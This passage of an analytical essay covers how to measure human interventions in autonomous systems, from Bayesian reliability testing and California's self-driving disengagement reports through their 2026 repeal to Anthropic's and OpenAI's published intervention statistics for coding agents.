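After an intervention, the agent continues from a situation that a person helped to create, so the rest of the task no longer tests the agent alone. Nobody sees what it would have done without the intervention. A correction may prevent later interventions or, if it is confusing, cause more.

A takeover also prevents further interventions. On one of the van's rides, its position estimate drifted by about two metres on the highway and stayed wrong, so the team ended the ride. This counts as one disengagement, the same as a driver braking too cautiously for a traffic light. A supervisor who gives up on a hopeless agent after five minutes also records one intervention, while a supervisor who keeps correcting a better agent may record six.

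One solution is to measure how much work the agent did before the first intervention in each task, since no earlier intervention can have affected this figure. A simpler measure is the share of tasks the agent finishes without help. For the van, this is 6 of 26 rides, or 23%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 44%. This share ignores how much help the other rides needed, so it is best used alongside the intervention rate.

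### Projecting a trend

Hong and colleagues treat a falling disengagement rate as a sign that a car's AI is becoming more reliable. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue against extrapolating from years of steady decline to conclude that a car will soon be safe enough to drive alone. In earlier work, they had fitted reliability growth models, which software engineers use to predict future failures from past ones, to 51 months of disengagements at Waymo, a self-driving car company. The models forecast disengagements well, particularly after the researchers corrected for past forecasting errors. Zhao and colleagues recommend them for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

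They also argue that safety drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, and that both driver and car can miss a danger that passes without an accident. How well drivers supervise may change as the car improves, so a falling intervention rate can reflect changes in the driver.

Their other objection, which would apply even if the drivers were perfect, is that a downward trend does not mean every update was an improvement. The model has little or no data on the latest version, which is the one that will be on the road, so its forecast rests almost entirely on older versions. If the latest update made the car much worse, the forecast would not change until the next failure came surprisingly early. This objection is strong when failures are rare and dangerous, but weaker for routine interventions on a coding agent, where a bad update would show up within days and probably do little damage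 in the meantime.

### Adding what is known beforehand

There is usually evidence about a system besides testing, and Zhao and colleagues use it to reduce the amount of testing needed. Bayesian statistics does this by starting with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updating it on the test results. But nobody knows enough to specify a full prior, so some of its details have to be invented, and these can determine the answer when there are few or no failures.

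Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less. The assessor states a target failure rate, ε, her probability, θ, that the system already meets it, and the lowest failure rate a real system could have. Many priors are consistent with these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in her claim that the failure rate is below some bound p.

For a test without failures, this worst-case prior has only two possible rates. It puts probability θ on ε exactly, the highest rate that still meets the target. The remaining 1 − θ goes on a rate at the bound p (strictly, just above it), because a system that breaks the claim by such a small margin is the hardest to detect. After n clean miles, the odds that the system is the good one are approximately:

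- θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as they are. Her odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1. That takes 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the distance in the RAND report. If she starts only 10% sure, her odds have to rise by a factor of 171, and she needs 476 million miles. The same formula works for less demanding claims. A company that is 90% sure its agent makes a serious error in at most one task in 10,000 could become 95% sure that the rate is below one in 1,000 after about 830 clean tasks, instead of 3,000.

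The comparison with RAND is inexact because "95% confidence" means different things in the two methods. For Kalra and Paddock, it means that a car with a failure rate at or above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. For Zhao and colleagues, it is the assessor's own probability that the car's failure rate is below the bound.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The method guarantees that the assessor's conclusion is no more optimistic than her stated beliefs and the test results justify, but it can't show that those beliefs are right. Being 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a very strong belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system, separate from the machine learning, that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The nearest equivalent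 for a software agent is a permission check outside the model. It can block the deletion of a database but won't detect a wrongly rounded tax bill, so strong prior confidence about ordinary errors would be much harder to justify.

Failures also raise the required mileage sharply. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a fleet with 43 deaths would need to show that its death rate is 20% below the human rate. Their method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion if the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. The worst-case prior also depends on the claim. Estimating the expected failure rate requires a different worst-case prior than estimating confidence in a bound, and using the wrong one gives results that are too optimistic.

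The 2020 method still assumes a constant rate and independent miles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the independence assumption and finds that clean test results can sometimes lower an assessor's confidence. This could happen, for example, if the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions, in which a poor system would also have a long clean run. Further testing is futile unless the assessor is confident enough at the start. The paper also finds that assuming independence is sometimes the conservative choice.

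Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, note that independence is easier to defend when uses are rare and the system effectively resets between them. An agent that starts each task with a clean copy of the files and no memory comes close to this, but when an agent works on one project for two weeks, a mistake on the first day can affect everything after it.

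Zhao and colleagues extend this analysis to new versions. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to support the claim in the earlier example, and then receives an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, she needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, she needs another 19 million clean miles. If she is 80% sure, she needs around 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch.

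This seems paradoxical, but she was 90% sure that the old version met the target, and she is only 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues advise against simply discarding the earlier evidence, though they think comparing the results with and without it can be informative.

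## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

Hong and colleagues modelled disengagement counts from the annual reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The insurance news site Claims Journal (2020) called the companies' figures a selective snapshot, but also the only standardized measure of self-driving technology available to the American public.

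### What the rule required

The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode in one of two situations:

- the autonomous technology had a detected failure
- the safe operation of the car required the test driver to take manual control immediately

For driverless cars, the second situation arose whenever the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the technology.

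The first trigger applies if a car's laser scanner fails and the software hands over control, and the second applies if the driver grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a cyclist. Switching to manual to park for lunch meets neither condition, so under the text of the rule it didn't belong in the report.

Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by January 1 covering the twelve months through November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether anyone was in the driver's seat, and a plain-language description of the cause. It also had to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started the disengagement. As the measure of exposure, it reported the autonomous miles each car drove each month.

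Two weaknesses in the rule later limited use of the data. Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so outsiders couldn't calculate the separate rates for freeways and city streets that Paz and colleagues recommend. Companies also kept the underlying data and sent the state only a summary.

### What the reports left out

The DMV listed most of the gaps in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), its announcement of the last reports. Companies didn't have to include testing in simulation, on private roads or in other states. They also left out systems below Level 3 on SAE International's automation scale, which assist a driver who must still watch the road.

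The largest gap in the reports was commercial service, because they did not cover cars operating under a deployment permit, which allowed a company to run a public service. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. All companies combined logged about 23 million test miles in the three reporting years to November 2025, so most of Waymo's driving produced no disengagement data.

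A California bill, AB 3061, would have required companies to report disengagements during both testing and deployment from July 2025. It evidently never took effect, because in February 2026 the DMV still said publicly that deployed cars were exempt.

#### Remote assistance

The reports also left out most of the help that driverless cars get from people working remotely. California now distinguishes remote drivers, who steer or brake the car in real time, from remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or a new goal when it can't handle a situation, while the car keeps driving itself.

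If a remote assistant tells a car how to get around a closed road, the autonomous mode stays on and there is no disengagement. The old rule covered a remote operator who switched the technology off, but not one who gave the car advice. The assistant does the same job as the engineer who told her coding agent which currency format to use. A fleet could therefore need human advice many times a day and still report zero disengagements.

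Neither the old reports nor the measures that replaced them count how often the cars ask for remote help. This number matters for staffing as well as reliability. If each car needs two minutes of help per hour, one assistant can serve at most 30 cars, and if each needs ten minutes, at most six. CBS News reports in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that state senator Dave Cortese has proposed limiting how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor. A sensible limit would be hard to choose without knowing how often the cars ask for help.

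### The figures

The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group that campaigns for stricter rules on self-driving cars, compared three companies' results in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
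| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million. The state's total for all companies was more than 9 million, including 4.192 million driverless miles. The table therefore appears to cover only cars with a safety driver on board.

At face value, Zoox's cars were three times as reliable as Waymo's and 94 times as reliable as Nuro's. Chance doesn't explain these gaps, since even the 95% intervals for Waymo and Zoox are far apart. But the DMV warns, with good reason, that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

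Waymo's own record shows why a trend is no easier to read than a ranking:

| Reporting year | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2017 | about 5,600 |
| 2018 | about 11,000 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 7,000–8,000 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

The first two figures come from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), and the third comes from *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). The distance per disengagement grew by about 75% a year between 2017 and 2020. At that rate, it would have reached roughly 490,000 miles by 2025, 25 times the actual figure.

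The earlier trend broke in 2021, when Waymo reported 292 disengagements, up from 21 in 2020. According to a Verge report reproduced on techyes, Waymo attributed the rise to the introduction of a new vehicle. If that is right, the two figures describe different vehicles, which is the problem Zhao and colleagues raise about forecasting from earlier versions.

Some trends in the reports reflect real improvement. Zoox reported one disengagement every 160 miles in 2017, according to The Robot Report, a trade news site. The rate was roughly one per 7,500 miles in 2021 and one per 60,682 in 2025. Changes in counting or routes alone seem unlikely to explain a nearly 400-fold difference.

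### How self-reporting distorts the count

A company that reports its own interventions applies the definition of an intervention, chooses what driving its cars do, decides which of that driving falls under the reporting scheme, and is judged on the result. Each of these can change the intervention rate without any change in the cars, even if the company reports honestly.

#### Applying the definition

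Robohub complained in February 2019 that different teams report different things, and The Robot Report wrote of the 2023 reports that "each company is left to determine what a disengagement is." The second trigger leaves the most room for interpretation, because somebody has to judge whether safety required the driver to take over.

For example, imagine three companies with identical cars, where drivers at each company take control 100 times. In 10 cases the software detected a fault, in 30 the driver was uneasy about what the car was going to do, and in 60 the driver was ending a trip. Company A replays the 30 uneasy cases in a simulator, concludes that only five were dangerous, and reports 15 disengagements. Company B trusts its drivers and reports 40. Company C reports all 100.

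The text of the rule supports A or B. But in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for dropping the reports, the California DMV described the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", which is how company C read it. If the DMV's description didn't match the rule's text, companies probably also disagreed about what counted.

Some disengagements depend on software settings instead of a person's judgement. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that a system is safe, describes automatic disengagements, which happen when the car detects a failure or high uncertainty about what to do. It warns that the threshold for them may change. If engineers raise the threshold, the number of automatic disengagements falls, but the driver has to catch more of the errors.

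#### Choosing the routes

Cruise and Zoox did their California testing in San Francisco, according to Hong and colleagues, and a mile downtown is much harder for a car than a mile on a quiet suburban road. Companies can also do their hardest testing in another state, where California's reports don't cover it. But a company that has mastered the easy streets will move its tests to harder ones, so its rate may get worse because its cars have improved.

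#### Moving miles between permits

Test miles on California's roads fell from over 9 million in one year to 4,498,066 in the next, according to the California DMV's announcement *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*. They then rose above 9 million again. Cruise's loss of its driverless permits in October 2023 probably explains part of the fall.

Waymo could run its established service under a deployment permit and use its testing permits for new vehicles and new areas. Its reported rate would then cover the driving it was least sure of. Zoox had no commercial permit in California, so its test miles would include its most familiar routes. This could explain some of the gap between the two companies' 2025 figures, but the reports don't give enough detail to tell.

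#### Being judged on the result

The press covers disengagement rates, so a company that interprets the definition broadly gets worse publicity. In 2017, Mercedes reported a disengagement almost every mile, while Waymo reported one every 5,600 miles. Some of that gap must reflect a real difference in reliability, but a company that logged every precautionary disengagement would also have ranked near the bottom.

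A company that wants a low count could tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. No one could have told from the reports whether any company did this.

The Cruise case shows how much a state can depend on a company's candour. In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. That was one serious crash with a video, and the DMV could not have checked thousands of one-line descriptions of routine takeovers in the same way.

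#### How large the distortion might be

If λ is a company's rate under a common definition and s is the number it reports divided by the number that definition would give, the published rate is:

- r = λ × s

The ratio of two companies' published rates is therefore the true ratio multiplied by s₁/s₂. In the example above, company C reports 6.7 times as many disengagements as company A. If real companies' reporting differed by that much, a published gap smaller than a factor of 6.7 would not show which company was better. Zoox's lead over Waymo, a factor of 3.2, is below that threshold, while Nuro's deficit against either of them is above it. Differences in routes add further uncertainty.

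More driving narrows the interval around r but leaves s unchanged. The same applies to any company that counts interventions on its own software agents.

### What researchers could learn from the records

Several studies have used the descriptions as well as the counts. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) used language-processing software to extract causes and effects from the reports of 2014 to 2020. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) used a clustering algorithm to group descriptions with similar wording in the 2023 reports, and Ward then labelled each group by hand. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) combined California's reports for 2020 to 2023 with federal crash data and concluded that the main technical failures were errors in perceiving and classifying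 objects.

These methods can sort what companies wrote, but the descriptions contain little detail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that the state's data doesn't show the underlying cause of a failure, which someone with access to a car's logs could find. A driver may write that the car braked for no reason, when the cause was a dirty sensor, an outdated map or a wrong prediction about a pedestrian.

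Nuro drove 3% of the miles in the table of 2025 figures but had 56% of the disengagements. An analysis that pooled all the companies' descriptions would therefore mostly be about Nuro's cars, or about whichever company counted disengagements most broadly.

#### Automatic and manual disengagements

Because companies had to report who started each disengagement, researchers can at least separate those started by the car from those started by the driver. The difference matters for a car that will later drive alone. Such a car may be able to pull over safely when its software detects a failure, but a failure that only the driver noticed would have gone undetected without her.

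A company could therefore improve its cars and see its total stay the same, if the software began to hand over in situations that drivers used to catch. A total that falls because the car hands over less often is good news only if the car is handling those situations correctly. Most press coverage used only the total, which can't distinguish these cases.

#### The relation to crashes

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* considers whether a regulator could require a disengagement rate proportional to human drivers' crash rate. Disengagement rates were falling fast enough to make this look feasible, but it depends on how many disengagements would otherwise have ended in a crash.

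Human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, according to the RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. Zoox had 16.5 disengagements per million miles in 2025. If one in nine of these would have become a crash without the driver, Zoox's cars would have crashed about as often as people do. The share would have to be one in 27 for Waymo and one in 800 for Nuro. The true share probably differs between companies, and nobody outside them can estimate it without the logs.

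A disengagement can also cause a crash. In October 2021, the autonomous system in a Pony.ai test car shut itself off because of a small rounding error in its software, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

Other crashes involve no disengagement. The Assembly's briefing cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. If a car brakes hard for no good reason and is hit from behind, its autonomous mode may have been on throughout.

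Cruise lost its permits in 2023 despite a good disengagement rate. It drove 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020, nearly level with Waymo, and about 42,000 in 2021, when Waymo's rate got much worse. Waymo went on to become the state's largest robotaxi operator. One company's history is weak evidence about the measure in general, but it suggests that the ranking was a poor guide to which companies were ready to drive without a person on board.

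### The argument over keeping the reports

The top-ranked companies were among the critics. The Robot Report's coverage of the 2017 figures cited Waymo's view that the disengagement reports no longer represented its testing. By February 2020, Claims Journal was reporting that leading companies questioned the value of the data.

By 2025 the industry had sharpened its case, telling the DMV that disengagements stop being meaningful as companies gain experience on the road. It argued that manufacturers now have more direct measures of safety, which compare their cars with human drivers. The argument is strong for Waymo, which has driven tens of millions of miles and can compare its crashes with those of human drivers instead of using disengagements as a substitute.

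A crash record is much weaker evidence for a company like Nuro, whose cars drove 157,561 miles in 2025. A human driver would be expected to have 0.3 reported crashes over that distance, so Nuro's cars could have none and still be far more dangerous than a person. Nuro's 244 disengagements are flawed evidence, but outsiders have little else to judge its cars by.

Consumer Watchdog noticed in the reports that Nuro had gone from one disengagement per 2,044 miles in 2024 to one per 646 in 2025, just as Uber was preparing to launch robotaxis with Nuro's technology. The group's reading was too simple, because the decline might reflect worse software, harder routes or a new vehicle, as Waymo said of its own decline in 2021. But a threefold change within one company is a good reason to ask questions, and without the reports nobody outside Nuro would have known about it.

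In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked state regulators to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city, and described driverless cars that had stopped in traffic for anywhere from a few minutes to several hours. The city wanted better information about these stops. It knew about them mainly from emergency calls, and expected that most went unreported because they happened late at night. Its complaint supports mandatory reporting in general but not disengagement counts in particular, which never included stalled cars in commercial service.

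### How the reports ended

The DMV published its proposed rules on April 25, 2025, and held a public hearing in June with manufacturers, consumer and privacy advocates, and local transport agencies. In December it published a revised version and wrote in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that it supported the industry's recommendation to remove disengagement reporting "altogether". The final rules, which the state adopted on April 28, 2026, removed the reporting requirement.

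The DMV gave three main reasons:

- Disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".
- They included voluntary and routine deactivations, so companies spent effort reporting events that had nothing to do with safety.
- Other measures in the new rules already covered the safety-relevant events.

The second reason is odd, because the old definition excluded routine deactivations. If companies were reporting them anyway, the state could have clarified the definition or asked companies to mark which disengagements were routine. It might reasonably have concluded that no wording would make companies count disengagements the same way, but it didn't give that reason.

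The third reason came from the industry. In the December statement, the DMV repeated the companies' argument that disengagements, system failures and cars stuck in the road all describe "essentially the same scenario", in which the car reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that makes a crash less likely. This is wrong for the disengagement most people picture, in which a test driver grabs the wheel and keeps driving, because that car never stops. In the final statement, the DMV more carefully called the scenarios "similar" and acknowledged that disengagements also include other events.

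### What replaced them

Companies now submit four kinds of operating data, along with crash reports in the federal format. Police can also issue notices when a car breaks a traffic law, and the company must forward these to the DMV.

| Measure | What companies report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
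| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves or drives it | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), slowing at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles travelled | The distance driven | Testing and deployment |

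The new measures fix some of the old problems. They cover commercial service, where Waymo does most of its driving. The car's sensors can record hard braking, so the count depends little on how nervous the driver is or on the company's judgement. An immobilization report includes how many minutes the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, which shows some of the severity that a plain count omits.

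The most important loss is the old rule's second trigger. A company must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. If a car misjudged a gap in traffic and the driver braked to prevent a collision, that was clearly a disengagement under the old rule, even if every sensor and program was working as designed. Now the company has to decide whether the car's bad decision is a malfunction.

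The measure most like the old one is therefore still open to self-reporting bias, and companies have a new incentive to read "malfunction" narrowly. The other measures would catch some of these cases. If the car itself brakes hard at the last moment, that may count as a hard-braking event, but only on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. That excludes much of the city driving in which pedestrians and cyclists are most at risk.

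The count of immobilizations also excludes stops that end without a human driver. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The Assembly's briefing gives the blackout as an example of the problem the new reports address, but also notes that the cars ultimately completed their trips. Under the new definition, a car that restarted by itself, or after advice from a remote assistant, would not count as immobilized, however long it had blocked the road.

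The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents Waymo's interests, praised the new regulations as a clear and workable path. The regulations also let the DMV act on what it learns by limiting a company's fleet size, hours, area or type of road. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo's last disengagement report, a year earlier, had shown an improvement on 2024. That report is consistent with the ban because it covered only test cars, and freeway driving may have gone badly while the overall rate improved. A separate disengagement rate for freeways might have given some warning, but it couldn't be calculated because in twelve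 years the state never collected miles by type of road.

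## Intervention counts published by AI companies

AI companies can see how people use their agents, so they can count interventions without asking anyone to report them. No regulator requires them to publish the results, and they choose what to count, as self-driving car companies do in California. Most of the figures published in 2026 come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some cover use by the public and others cover use by the companies' own staff.

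### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published its study of agent autonomy on 18 February 2026, using millions of interactions from Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish, and from its public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Anthropic has no reliable way to link one API request to the next, so it studied 998,481 tool calls in isolation. An agent that edits files hundreds of times is therefore more likely to appear in the sample than one that sends a single email.

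Most of the findings, apart from the timings, depend on Claude's judgement. To protect users' privacy, Claude reads the conversations instead of Anthropic's researchers. It judges how complex the task was, why the work stopped and whether a person was involved, and the researchers check its answers against internal data where they can. This is a sensible way to handle private data on this scale, but outsiders can't check the labels, and adding more sessions won't correct a mistake that Claude makes consistently.

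The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's staff and the doubling in Claude Code's success rate also come from this study. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty. The doubling applies only to the hardest level, while the fall is an average across sessions. That average could have fallen because staff gave Claude a larger share of easy jobs. For example, if easy jobs needed two interventions and hard ones needed eight, a drop in the share of hard jobs from 57% to 22% would account for the whole fall.

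Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave some evidence against this explanation in June. It reports that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year, including on the most complex and open-ended tasks. It gives no numbers for that rate, but it reports that the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

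This success rate partly measures intervention. A session counts as successful only if another copy of Claude, acting as judge, finds that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. A session in which an engineer made one correction and got a perfect result therefore falls into the remaining 24%, along with outright failures. If Anthropic used the same test in its February study, the higher success rate and the lower intervention count were partly the same finding.

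### How long an agent works before it stops

Anthropic also measures how long each turn lasts. A Claude Code turn ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts it. The user stops the agent only in the last case, so turn duration is not the time between interventions. An agent that fixes a bug in 40 seconds without help has a much shorter turn than one that struggles for half an hour until the user gives up.

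Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. More capable models may finish the same work sooner, and so may an agent that splits a job among several copies of itself. Users who attempt more ambitious work make turns longer. Turn duration also depends on how Anthropic runs a model, since its fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly.

Nearly every percentile below the 99th was as stable as the median, so the growth was confined to the longest turns. Anthropic points out that these turns grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each launch. This is reasonable evidence that users were also becoming more willing to leave the agent alone, though the use of a seven-day average and users' gradual switch to new models could also have smoothed out the jumps.

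Anthropic suggests two reasons for the later decline in turn duration. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from their holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. If so, turns became shorter without any change in what the agent could do.

The longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic compares this figure with an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The gap between the two figures is poor support for this conclusion, because METR's is human working time and Anthropic's is the agent's running time. An agent may well do five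 hours of human work in 42 minutes, and Anthropic acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full auto-approval, which removes these requests, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%.

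These trends are compatible because, as people come to trust an agent, they move from checking before each action to watching and stepping in. Suppose the engineer's agent is about to edit the wrong file. In her first week, she approves each action, so she sees the proposed edit and refuses it. Two months later, she has turned off approval requests, so she notices the wrong edit as it happens and stops the agent. She caught the same mistake both times, but only the second catch is an interruption, so interruptions can rise without any increase in errors.

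If approvals were counted as well, the intervention rate would fall with experience instead of rising. For example, if each turn contained ten actions and everyone without full auto-approval approved each one, new users would give 800 approvals and interrupt 5 times in 100 turns. Experienced users would give 600 approvals and interrupt 9 times, so their total would be about a quarter lower.

Anthropic suggests that the rise may also be due to experienced users having a better sense of when the agent needs help, or attempting harder tasks. The sample could also contribute. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published must have averaged about five a day. The early-session figures include everybody who tried the product, but only very heavy users remain in the late-session figures, and they may have worked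 differently from the start. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much each person's habits changed.

Anthropic's figure for new users is close to the 4.5% that Baumann and colleagues found in open-source developers' logs, which suggests it is roughly right. But the figure leaves out objections that users raise in their next message, which were about ten times as common as interruptions in those logs.

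### Why the work stops

Anthropic asked Claude to work out the reasons for 500,000 user interruptions and for the pauses in 500,000 completed turns. The table shows the most common reasons, with similar ones grouped together.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
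| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The person wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users made at least 19% of the interruptions because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements, not because of an error. It is unclear how many of the other interruptions were responses to errors. The largest group combines corrections, which suggest that the agent went wrong, with missing context, which only the user may have known. The listed reasons also leave out about a third of all interruptions. Claude inferred these reasons from the transcripts, whereas Guo and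 colleagues asked the people themselves.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that coding agents rarely ask. Both findings could be true, since the studies cover different users and products, but the difference could also come from how each study defined asking.

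Four of the five common reasons Claude stops are things a careful assistant would sometimes need to raise, and the fifth, gathering test results, often requires something only the user can run. An intervention rate that included these stops would penalise Claude for behaviour that Anthropic deliberately trains into it.

### Estimates of human involvement

Anthropic used Claude to estimate what share of tool calls on its public API involved a person in any way, which is a much weaker condition than an intervention. The estimate was 73% overall, 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws without direction. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may set more of the complex tasks.

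These figures are upper bounds because Claude's mistakes went mainly in one direction. When Anthropic's researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it decided that nobody was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. Many transcripts contain text from people who aren't steering the agent, such as a customer's comment that the agent is moderating. If h is the true share of calls with a person involved, and f is the share of the remaining calls that Claude mislabels, then:

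- measured share = h + f(1 − h)

Since f can't be negative, the true share is no higher than the measured one. If f were 20%, the true share would be 66% instead of 73%. The shares for simple and complex tasks would fall to 84% and 59%, and the gap between them would grow from 20 to 25 points.

The bound applies only to what Claude can read in the transcript. Anthropic notes that a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, outside the transcript, so total human oversight could be higher than 73%. An average over all calls also doesn't show whether people are involved where it matters most. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible, so the average would hardly change even if no person had been involved in any of them.

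### The user's expertise

In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) added two more measures of human involvement, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The first is who makes the decisions. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A user who never interrupts may therefore still direct most of the work through her prompts.

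The second measure, the number of actions the agent takes per prompt, averaged about ten. It rose with the user's expertise, from about five for novices to 12 for experts. Expertise here means how well someone knows the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert on a script that reconciles her accounts.

Much of this gap reflects what experts work on. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step on the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

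Longer turns may also explain some of the rise in interruptions with experience. If new users got five actions per prompt and interrupted 5% of turns, they would interrupt once per 100 actions. If experienced users got 12 actions per prompt and interrupted 9% of turns, they would interrupt once per 133 actions, which is a higher rate per turn but a lower rate per action. The action counts group users by subject knowledge, while the interruption rates group them by experience with Claude Code, so this calculation shows only that the trend could reverse if interruptions were counted per action.

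The expertise ratings can't show whether experts intervene more. Claude assigned them partly based on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse, so users who made good corrections were more likely to be rated as experts. The same rule may inflate the link between expertise and success, though the study's other signals of expertise, such as precise instructions, don't have this problem.

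Whether a session succeeded is important for interpreting a low intervention count. Anthropic's strictest test of success requires evidence such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met it 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A person who gives up stops intervening, so a novice's failed session could have fewer interventions than a session that an expert rescued.

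### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how the company's research staff use coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

Press reports differ on whether the hours refer to the agent's running time or to the time a human would need. The newsletter The Rundown AI wrote of tasks "lasting four to eight hours", which sounds like running time, while eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* described tasks that would take a human that long. eWeek is right, because OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, which it approximated by estimating how long a human would need. The confusion is understandable, since OpenAI's report also states that agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

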